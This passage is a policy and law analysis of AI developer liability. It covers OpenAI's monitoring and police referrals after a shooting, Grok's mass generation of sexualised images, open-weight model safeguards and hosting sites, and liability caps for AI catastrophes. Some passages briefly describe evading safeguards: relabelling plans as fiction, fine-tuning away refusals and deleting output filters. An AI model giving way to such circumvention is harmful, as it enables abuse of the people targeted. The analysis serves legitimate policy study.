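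The claim that ChatGPT assisted the attack requires different evidence. If Van Rootselaar could have found the same advice in a minute with a search engine, a refusal from ChatGPT would probably have changed little. Encouragement over many months, or help with an unusual device, would be harder to find elsewhere. The September suits also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. Under *Taamneh*, aiding and abetting requires more than knowing that criminals use an ordinary service.

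### Is a chatbot a product?

British Columbia accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product. Product liability covers defective goods, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to apply it to information. In 1991 the federal appeals court for California rejected such a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court treated the physical book, but not the ideas in it, as a product.

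Like the encyclopedia, a chatbot supplies words, but the company also designs how the chatbot behaves. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company, to the extent that the claim rested on defects in the app's design. She was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Her ruling does not bind the court in California or the one hearing the Florida State cases.

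If courts treated ChatGPT as a product, OpenAI would not necessarily be liable for every crime by a user. Many courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which makes the test much like negligence. The plaintiffs could argue, for example, that a safer chatbot would keep refusing to help when a user relabels a real plan as fiction. They would not have to prove that any employee knew about the user, so a developer could not improve its legal position by declining to read conversations. However, it might design the chatbot to refuse anything violent, including a novelist's request.

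The First Amendment defence could give OpenAI less reason to improve ChatGPT and an incentive to employ fewer reviewers. If courts protected ChatGPT's answers as speech but still required OpenAI to report dangerous users it knew about, the company might owe damages for failing to report users whose messages its reviewers had read, but not for what ChatGPT had written.

### Does the law reward a developer for not looking?

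A developer that is liable only for what it knows may prefer not to monitor its users, as eBay avoided screening its listings. Suppose that ten users a year will commit attacks, each doing $50 million of harm. Monitoring costs $30 million. It flags eight of the attackers, but staff mistakenly dismiss two of them and refer six to the police, who stop four. Monitoring therefore prevents $200 million of harm, not counting the harm from false alarms and lost privacy.

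| When the developer is liable | Its cost if it monitors | Its cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff knew of the danger and did not report it | $130 million | $0 |
| The same, but courts excuse honest mistakes | $30 million | $0 |
| Ordinary monitoring would have revealed the danger, and it made no report | $130 million | $400 million |
| Always (strict liability) | $330 million | $500 million |

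A developer that is liable only for known dangers saves $130 million by not monitoring. Excusing honest mistakes reduces this saving but does not remove it, because monitoring still costs money and a developer that doesn't monitor owes nothing. The developer chooses to monitor only if it is also liable for dangers it should have discovered, or if it is strictly liable. A legal duty to monitor, as Hamdani proposed for internet companies, would also lead it to monitor if the penalty for ignoring the duty exceeded $130 million.

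If courts let the Tumbler Ridge claims proceed because staff had flagged the user, and dismissed the Florida State claims because nobody had flagged the user, other developers might conclude that monitoring users increases their liability. Courts could prevent this by asking in both cases what a reasonably careful developer would have found. They would then have to decide how many conversations a company should scan and how many staff it should employ, which judges are poorly equipped to do.

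Liability also depends heavily on what counts as a company's knowledge. OpenAI's software may flag a conversation that no employee reads. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with millions of messages. If only a human reader's knowledge counts, a company can reduce its liability by understaffing its review team. Counting every automated flag as knowledge would instead let a company reduce its liability by making the software less sensitive.

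A developer might also delete conversations quickly or encrypt them so that its staff cannot read them. Both measures protect honest users, so a court could not assume that the company adopted them to avoid liability. Corley's order gives developers another reason to consider these measures, because it shows that stored conversations may become public.

OpenAI promised in February 2026 to detect dangerous users better, and it has not cut back its monitoring. This is weak evidence against the worry that liability will lead developers to monitor users less, because the company was under intense political pressure and no court had yet held it liable for what its staff knew. A large developer also has to think about its reputation. The worry is greater for small companies that get little public scrutiny.

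### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had started to revise its rules on police referrals several months earlier, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the revised rules, reviewers may refer a user to police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. If OpenAI relaxed the rules before the shooting, the change cannot have been a response to it.

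In the letter, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who open new accounts, and regular reviews of the thresholds for automated flags. It did so two days after meeting Canadian ministers and about two months before the April lawsuits. Geist reports that the justice minister had told the company to change or face regulation. The threat of new rules therefore probably mattered more at this stage than the threat of damages.

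In March the AI minister asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged over the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He later said OpenAI would do so, but the company did not specifically confirm this (BetaKit, *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, describes how the company reviews conversations. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. It may also close a banned user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal. The document does not say how many reviewers the company employs or how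 often banned users return.

OpenAI has since begun to tell parents when it bans their teenager over violence, if their accounts are linked (Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). A mistaken message to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken call to the police. But parents without linked accounts aren't told, and a violent or abusive parent could make matters worse.

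On October 30, while the lawsuits were pending, OpenAI announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT would say. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the chatbot will give less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers, even if that detail is available elsewhere online. It will no longer reconstruct those attacks in detail, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI is also working on stricter limits for users it believes are under 18, even if their conversations show no sign of violent intent. It is also working on ending conversations in which someone is fixating on violence.

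These limits are the clearest example so far of a developer restricting harmless users after attacks by others. A historian or a victim's relative may lose a useful answer, while an attacker can look elsewhere. But some attackers study earlier shootings closely, and a chatbot that compares them in detail may strengthen a fixation more than a list of search results would. Without figures on refused requests and prevented harm, nobody can say whether OpenAI has become too cautious. The timing also does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

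### Privacy and false alarms

OpenAI said in the October announcement that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. At that rate it would make a little over 800 referrals a year. Even if all of them went to the FBI, they would equal only about 4 or 5% of the preliminary inquiries the bureau has recently opened each year, so OpenAI is not yet sending the police reports in the huge numbers that banks send the Treasury.

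Even a small number of referrals can include many mistakes. OpenAI says it tries not to over-enforce its rules because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting raises privacy concerns (Seek Your Sounds). Geist warns that lower thresholds for reporting would subject innocent users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch everyone more closely. He adds that the same standard would presumably apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle those too.

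AppSo notes that users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, which would hide some of those who most need help. *Tarasoff* raised a similar concern about therapists' patients, but a chatbot user can more easily switch to another service or run an open-weight model at home. The former analyst in Florida confided in ChatGPT before most people had heard that OpenAI might report them. Once the practice is well known, future attackers may be less open, and monitoring may achieve less than his case suggests.

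Federal privacy law may not prevent such reports. AppSo explains that the Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose users' messages in an emergency but does not require it to. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling concerned sealing court records, so it does not settle how another judge would rule if a user sued over a mistaken referral.

Geist would begin by making companies publish their standards for referral and the number of users they report each year. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To show whether it reports too many people, OpenAI would have to publish, along with the number of referrals, how many the police considered serious, how many they found baseless, and how many attackers its reviewers had seen and dismissed.

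## Sexual deepfakes from hosted and open-weight models

OpenAI could close the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account because ChatGPT is a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to close. People use both kinds of model to make sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made images of real people naked or in sexual poses. This allows a comparison of what each kind of developer can do about the same harm.

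Ding et al. (2026) describe psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm to victims of sexual deepfakes, most of them women and girls, some of whom withdraw from online life for fear of harassment. The people who make the images are hard to trace. On a typical "nudifier" site, the first few pictures are free and a new user needs only an email address (Koever, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026). Even if a victim finds the person responsible, that person may be a schoolboy with no money to pay damages.

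### Grok in January 2026

On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave users of his social network X a feature for altering photographs with its chatbot, Grok. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the result publicly, under the original photograph.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) separately estimated for the New York Times that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (*Elon Musk’s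 Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The two figures are compatible because the Center's total also includes images of men and children.

With a sample this large, chance hardly affects the 65%. The Center's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could move it by about a fifth in either direction. A bigger uncertainty is how many of the 3 million images did harm. The Center counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it did not check whether the people shown had consented (Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*).

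xAI limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14 (Newswav). The first step left the feature available to anyone willing to pay, though it also linked each user to a means of payment and so made him easier to trace. After the second, Grok mostly ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis, as Conger and colleagues found. But the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing real people (Engadget). xAI was therefore stricter on X, where journalists could count the images, than in the app, where they could not.

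Several countries blocked Grok during the scandal, according to SpaceDaily. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations in January. xAI imposed its restrictions before any court had ruled on its liability, so governments probably influenced it more than the prospect of damages did. Governments also seem to have influenced OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge. xAI could have acted sooner, because the necessary safeguards were known. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse plain requests to undress someone (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

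### The lawsuits against xAI

A group of women have filed a proposed class action against xAI in California. In July 2026 a judge let them remain anonymous because they reasonably feared retaliation (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Neither ruling addressed whether xAI is liable.

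Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, filed her own suit against xAI and X on November 18. She alleges that several X accounts, whose owners are not defendants, asked Grok to sexualise a photograph of her and that Grok posted the results, including one with her hijab removed. She says that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else (Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). The court has not yet tested these claims.

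xAI did more than fail to stop its users, since its own system made the images and posted them. This should make it harder for the company to rely on Section 230, which protects internet companies only from liability for information that somebody else provides. The plaintiffs also have less trouble with causation than the families in Tumbler Ridge. They don't have to show what the police would have done with a warning, because the image is itself the injury and a refusal would have prevented Grok from making it.

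In August, Minnesota began enforcing a ban on apps and websites that let users generate sexual deepfakes, with fines of $500,000 (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and the US Justice Department supported the request. Judge Donovan Frank refused in September, calling the state's decision to target the tools "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*).

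### Who must act under the new laws

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The European Union took a different approach in an amendment to its AI Act, and that amendment has applied since December 2, 2026. The table shows who has a duty under each law.

| Law | Who has the duty | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Anyone who publishes images | Not to knowingly publish an intimate image, real or AI-made, without consent |
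| Take It Down Act | Platforms that carry users' posts | To remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request |
| EU ban | Providers of AI systems | Not to offer a system meant for making such images, or one that readily makes them and lacks adequate safeguards |
| EU ban | Users of AI systems | Not to use any system for this purpose |
| Minnesota's ban | Apps and websites | Not to let users generate such images |

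The Take It Down Act places no duty on a model's developer unless the developer also runs a platform. Its removal rule took effect in May 2026, too late for most of the people Grok's users targeted in January. Like a copyright notice, a removal request identifies one image, so the platform doesn't have to guess which posts are unlawful. But a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from liability, and the Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for getting it restored. The platform therefore has little reason to reject a dubious request.

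A removal rule also does nothing for victims who don't find the images. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites. They report that one in six of the women is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, although they found live manipulated images of only eight. They attribute most of the harm to small sites, often based abroad, where a removal deadline is hard to enforce.

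The EU ban applies earlier, when a company offers the tool. According to the text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the provider of a system not built for undressing people breaks the law only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and its safeguards are inadequate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This is close to a negligence rule, with the advantage that developers must replace old filters once competitors have shown that better ones work.

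Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower. A nudifier company with a turnover of €1 million can therefore be fined at most €70,000. Shavell's model predicts that such a limit will weaken deterrence, and the limit is lowest for the small companies that specialise in nudifier apps. Regulators can partly make up for this by putting pressure on larger companies. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifier apps off their services (European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

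The Take It Down Act and the EU ban cover only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit acts. Many of the pictures Grok made in January showed women in bikinis, so they would probably fall outside both laws.

In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, written for a Swedish civil-liberties group, Alexandersson (2026) expects the EU ban to cause overblocking, because an AI system can hardly verify whether the person in a photograph has consented and a company would rather refuse too much than risk an enormous fine. He is probably right that companies will refuse some lawful requests, but the loss should be smaller than when they refuse questions about computer security, because few people have a good reason to digitally undress someone else in a photograph. The regulation also exempts medical uses and, with consent, programs that show customers how clothes would look on them.

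### What an open-weight developer can do before release

The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse, but someone with modest skill can often undo this by training the model a little further. A separate filter that checks the model's output is even easier to remove, since the user controls the computer it runs on. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable precaution, because the model never learns it.

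Stability AI filtered nudity out of the training images for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image model released in November 2022. The filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary photographs of people. Users complained that the model drew bodies badly, and the company relaxed the filter in the next version a few weeks later. Users who disliked the filtering could also keep using the earlier models, which Stability AI could not withdraw.

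Filtering training data has worked better for text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of language models. The models did as well as before on unrelated tasks, and they resisted relearning the material through further training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text) on the subject. But they could still use dangerous information that a user gave them. The models were small by current standards, and knowledge of biology may be easier to remove than a skill that a model can work out for itself.

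A more recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because hacking depends largely on general skill at programming and reasoning, which the company wanted to improve.

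Those 9.5 points may still matter if they include the hardest attacks, but a test score does not measure how much harm the filtering prevented. The model is also less useful to defenders. Still, the example shows that a developer can take a burdensome precaution with an open-weight model even though it will have no control over the users.

A developer can test whether such precautions have worked before it releases a model. Tests of an open-weight model should cover what it can do after further training, since users will try this. The developer can also offer the model on its own servers first and watch how people misuse it. Moonshot published the weights 12 days after it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which left little time to discover problems. If a test reveals a serious danger, the developer can still withhold the weights, but once it has published them it can only improve the next version.

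Licence terms cost a developer almost nothing to add, but they probably do little to stop anonymous users. Stability AI's policy forbids using its models to make intimate images of real people without their consent (ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Harassment and Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*). Someone who runs the model at home can ignore this without the company knowing. The terms have more effect on a business that builds an app on the model, because the business can be identified and has something to lose.

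### Hosting sites

Most users of open-weight models either use an app or website that runs the model for them or download a version that someone else has altered. The companies that host these apps and files can still restrict access to them after the developer has lost control of the model.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image models that users had adapted to depict particular people, mostly on the site Civitai. Users had downloaded these versions nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the versions depicted women.

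Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, forbids nonconsensual sexual content. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the site nevertheless hosted dozens of models built to make pornographic images of female celebrities. In June 2026 the nonprofit AI Forensics tested the models behind the site's most prominent image-editing Spaces, demos that visitors can run in a browser. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress them, and seven of the top nine complied. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output (AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026)).

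AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing Spaces and recorded what visitors asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, which is about 61% of all requests. The light filter in the earlier example stops 90% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of 1,000 requests to these Spaces, it would stop about 545 of the 606 that sought to sexualise someone and 8 of the other 394. Fewer than 2% of its refusals would be mistakes, compared with 96% in the example about security flaws. Some of the people depicted may have consented, but a filter on such a site would clearly do much more good than harm.

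The hosting site could also test the Spaces themselves. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a prototype that does this automatically. Because some people make sexual images consensually, the program checks both for nudity and for whether the face in the result still belongs to the person in the original photograph. AI Forensics ran it on Hugging Face, found Spaces that could undress people, and takes this as proof that screening is feasible. A site that used such a program would not need to read its visitors' private requests.

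### Do users move to open-weight models?

Kraakman's third condition is that gatekeepers can prevent the misconduct whatever alternatives the market offers. If liability makes hosted services refuse, some of their users will turn to open-weight models. Let s be the share of refused users who switch, and let k be the harm from a switched request compared with the harm from the original one. Refusing users reduces total harm as long as

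sk < 1.

For example, if half of the users switch to open-weight models and each new image does 1.5 times as much harm (k = 1.5), total harm still falls by a quarter. The ratio k could be above 1, because an altered open-weight model may produce more explicit images than a hosted one. It could also be below 1, because Grok posted its images publicly under the victim's own photograph, while someone who makes an image at home may never show it to anyone. Nobody has measured k or the share of users who switch.

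Grok provides indirect evidence that s is well below 1. People who wanted sexual deepfakes had many ways to make them before December 2025. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) had identified nearly 200 nudifying programs that people without technical skills could use within minutes. If everyone willing to make such images had already been using those programs, a new feature on X would have added few images, but Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Many of its users probably joined in because it was free, easy and popular at the time, and most of them would not have searched for another tool if Grok had refused.

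But when mainstream chatbots refuse, determined users will gather wherever they can still get these images, which may explain why 61% of the requests to AI Forensics' Spaces were to sexualise someone. The figure doesn't show how many of the visitors had switched from a hosted service, or how many users gave up after being refused.

The hosting sites provide better evidence of switching. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Two months later 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban may still have reduced harm, since the earlier count found nearly 35,000 such models and the copies may have been harder to find. But because the ban covered only one site, users could move to another. A rule for every large hosting site would resemble dram shop law, which applies equally to the next bar a drunk customer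 tries.

Alexandersson warns that the EU ban could push people towards less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. These developers would be as hard to sue as the users. This seriously limits what any European or American law can do, though the limit matters less if most users are opportunists who find their tools through app stores and search engines.

How much harm a careful open-weight developer can prevent also depends on the models already available. A new image model that cannot draw nudity will prevent few deepfakes, because older ones already make convincing images and nobody can recall the copies. Hackers gain more from having the newest model. On December 3, Moonshot's filtered model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led all open-weight models on an index of general ability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). An attacker could not have downloaded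 a better open-weight model from another developer.

### Should open-weight developers be liable?

The best argument for holding open-weight developers liable is that they cannot undo publication. The developer of a hosted model can correct a mistake in days, as xAI did on X, so it has less need to foresee every misuse. An open-weight developer has to find the problem before release, and it may spend too little on looking if others will bear the harm. Making only the developers of hosted models liable would give developers another reason to publish their weights. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models for this kind of harm.

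The main argument against liability is that an open-weight developer keeps even less of the value it creates than a chatbot company does. Suppose a model is worth $100 million in total to the people who use or benefit from it, but the developer earns only $5 million of this by selling support to businesses. Criminals do $20 million of harm with the model, and the developer could halve that harm by spending $1 million on filtering the training data.

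| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's profit | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Publishes without filtering | $5 million | $80 million |
| Negligence | Filters the data, then publishes | $4 million | $89 million |
| Strict liability | Does not publish | $0 | $0 |

Under strict liability, the developer would lose $6 million even if it filtered the data, so it would not release the model. Negligence gives the best result if courts recognise that filtering was worth its cost. This would be harder than judging a filter on a hosted service, because courts would have to estimate what thousands of strangers might do with the model.

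Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence is especially strong here. He counts defensive uses and independent research among the benefits of open models, and a court applying negligence can weigh those benefits against the harm. A hospital can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its software without sending the code to another company. Outside researchers can examine the model for dangers that its developer missed or chose not to look for. Such research matters more if the threat of liability discourages developers from testing their own models. Ramakrishnan also notes that product liability may not cover open-source release.

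These benefits differ greatly between models. Hardly anyone needs an undressing tool for defensive purposes, and researchers can study the problem with synthetic pictures, as AI Forensics did. But designers, film-makers and scientists may also use the general image model that somebody alters to make such a tool. A court that held the general model's developer liable for every alteration would put those uses at risk. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to pursue first the person who altered the model for this purpose and then the site that hosts the result.

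The EU ban partly draws this line. According to Alexandersson, someone who adapts an open-weight model to undress people and shares the adapted model is the provider of a banned system, and the usual open-source exemption does not apply. It is less clear whether the ban covers the original developer, who may have published only the weights. Even if it does, the developer is responsible only for images that users can produce without "significant technical modification". If courts decide that further training is a significant modification but deleting a filter is not, developers will have a reason to build safeguards that are harder to remove. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

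The person who altered the model may be as anonymous as its users, leaving the hosting site as the party that victims and regulators can find. If a site is liable only after someone reports a particular model, it can remove that model and keep hosting thousands of useful ones. But victims rarely know which model was used on their photograph, so most reports would have to come from researchers or the site's own tests. The law would probably have to require sites to run these tests, as with the monitoring of users.

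## Harm too large for the developer to pay

Victims of a deepfake or a school shooting may sue a large developer because it can pay damages that the user can't afford. But the damages from a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, could exceed the developer's assets. The developer would then be judgment-proof too, and Shavell's analysis of a person with $30,000 would apply to it even if it were worth a trillion dollars.

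### What developers own

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion. According to the Associated Press, the share sale was worth about $81 billion, and investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

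Victims could collect from Anthropic's cash, but not much of its $1.75 trillion market value, which reflects future profits that investors expect and a catastrophe might wipe out. If Anthropic went bankrupt, victims would have to share what was left with computing suppliers claiming money for broken contracts. The market value matters more than the cash for deterrence, because shareholders would lose all of that value in a bankruptcy.

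Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay it easily, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might survive only by raising more money from investors, but Anthropic could now pay from its cash.

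Two past disasters and one hypothetical give a rough idea of what a catastrophe might cost. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, at about $10 billion. In 2015 Cambridge University and Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated that a cyberattack that blacked out the north-eastern United States would cost the economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, about half of it from death and illness. A large developer could pay for another NotPetya, but the blackout might bankrupt it and a pandemic certainly would.

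Courts would not award all of these losses as damages. American tort law usually does not compensate a shop that only loses sales because its street has no power. Ramakrishnan wants courts to compensate some purely economic losses when a model behaves much as a serious criminal would. The current limit on damages makes bankruptcy less likely but also gives developers less reason to prevent a blackout.

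### Why negligence can deter better

Suppose a developer has $1 trillion in assets, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping someone cause $10 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $800 million would halve that risk.

| Expected cost of the catastrophe | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| To the developer under strict liability | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
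| To the developer under negligence | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |

The precaution is clearly worth buying, but the developer skips it under strict liability. Care would only make bankruptcy less likely, so the developer would spend $800 million to save itself $500 million. Under negligence the developer buys it, because due care frees it from liability altogether.

Shavell proved in 1986 that this advantage is general. An injurer starts to take due care under negligence at a level of assets where he would still take too little under strict liability. In this example, a developer buys the precaution under negligence if it has more than $800 billion, but under strict liability only if it has more than $1.6 trillion. With less than $800 billion, it doesn't buy the precaution under either rule.

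Ramakrishnan uses this argument against strict liability for the most dangerous AI capabilities. He adds that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that better testing and safeguards may save the company from ruin. Strict liability may therefore leave decisions to executives and programmers who worry less about the risk.

One of his examples suggests that the advantage can be smaller than he claims. In it, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The costs and risks in the table are his, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

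| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or the comprehensive programme. But the developer would not adopt the comprehensive one even if courts always excused developers that did. It could choose the basic programme, accept that it would be liable, and expect to lose only $60 million in total. It would need $30 billion in assets before the comprehensive programme became cheaper.

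If courts required only the advanced programme, the developer would comply, because $50 million is less than $60 million. When a developer has few assets relative to the harm it could cause, a lower standard of care may therefore make it safer than the ideal standard would.

The developer also has to trust the courts to recognise due care. A developer with $1 trillion in assets buys the $800 million precaution only if it expects a careful developer to win more than 60% of the time. Jurors who have just lived through a $10 trillion disaster may doubt that the developer was careful.

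A catastrophe could also destroy much of the developer's business whatever a court decided, as customers left and governments stepped in. If the developer would lose half of its $1 trillion this way, due care would save it only $750 million under a negligence rule, so it would skip the precaution. Fear of such losses gives a developer some reason to be careful under any rule, but it reduces the advantage of a negligence rule.

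### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a reactor might cause, and the companies that built reactors feared ruin. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed both problems, and in 2024 Congress extended it to 2065.

The act puts the cost of an accident on the plant's operator, whose insurance covers the liability of whoever was at fault, including a supplier that made a faulty part. After a serious release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so its liability is close to strict.

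Operators must have $500 million of private insurance for each large nuclear plant, an amount regulators last raised in 2024. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, payable in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the owners' payments total roughly $16 billion. The industry is not liable for damage beyond that, but Congress has promised to decide how to compensate the victims.

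An operator with one reactor would pay only about 1% of the second layer after its own accident, so this layer gives it little direct reason to be careful. But it would pay the same after an accident at another operator's plant, which gives it a reason to care how other operators behave. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry polices itself. Insurers and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the operators run, both send engineers to inspect plants. The institute once showed a utility's board and the regulator the warnings it had given and the utility had ignored, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives.

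Critics call the cap a subsidy because it gives the industry free protection against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy is very uncertain, because these accidents are so rare that estimates depend heavily on guesses about their probability. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million a year for each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000.

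Defenders of the cap reply that the government has never had to pay for an accident that exceeded it, and that bankruptcy would limit what an operator paid anyway. The first point is weak, because insurance has value even when no one makes a claim. The second is stronger. Japan put no cap on liability, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011 the plant's owner, Tepco, could not pay the victims without government money.

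Trout wants a similar system for AI catastrophes. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap does no harm if it is well above what the developer could pay, and that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. The system would also keep premiums affordable for an industry with large external benefits.

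Gabriel Weil disagrees about the liability cap, arguing in *Your AI Breaks It?* that it makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims. In the nuclear industry, regulators can deter unsafe conduct because they know how to make a plant safe, but nobody yet knows what rules would make advanced AI safe.

The growth of AI companies strengthens Weil's objection. When Trout proposed the system in 2024, $200 billion was more than any AI start-up was worth. Anthropic's shareholders now have far more than that to lose, so a $200 billion cap would reduce their possible loss. In the example with $1 trillion in assets, the cap would cut the $800 million precaution's value to the developer to $200 million under negligence and $100 million under strict liability, so the developer would skip it under either rule.

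Sharing the cost may also work less well for AI. American electric utilities were mostly local monopolies when they set up their institute, so they lost little by sharing advice. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. But there are only a few leading developers, so each would pay a large part of any shared layer and have a strong reason to worry about a careless rival.

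### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

People who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's 1986 article, a person with $30,000 could buy $100,000 of coverage, but 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never bear. This is one reason to make insurance compulsory.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who might cause $1,000,000 of harm. Without insurance, that person gains $100 on average by cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If they must buy $500,000 of cover, and the insurer can see how careful they are, the same precaution saves them $500 in premiums.

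If an insurer cannot observe a policyholder's precautions, insurance can make the policyholder less careful. The premium also leaves the policyholder with less to lose, as a higher loan repayment does in Pitchford's model. AI insurers would often face this problem because much of a developer's care is hard to observe.

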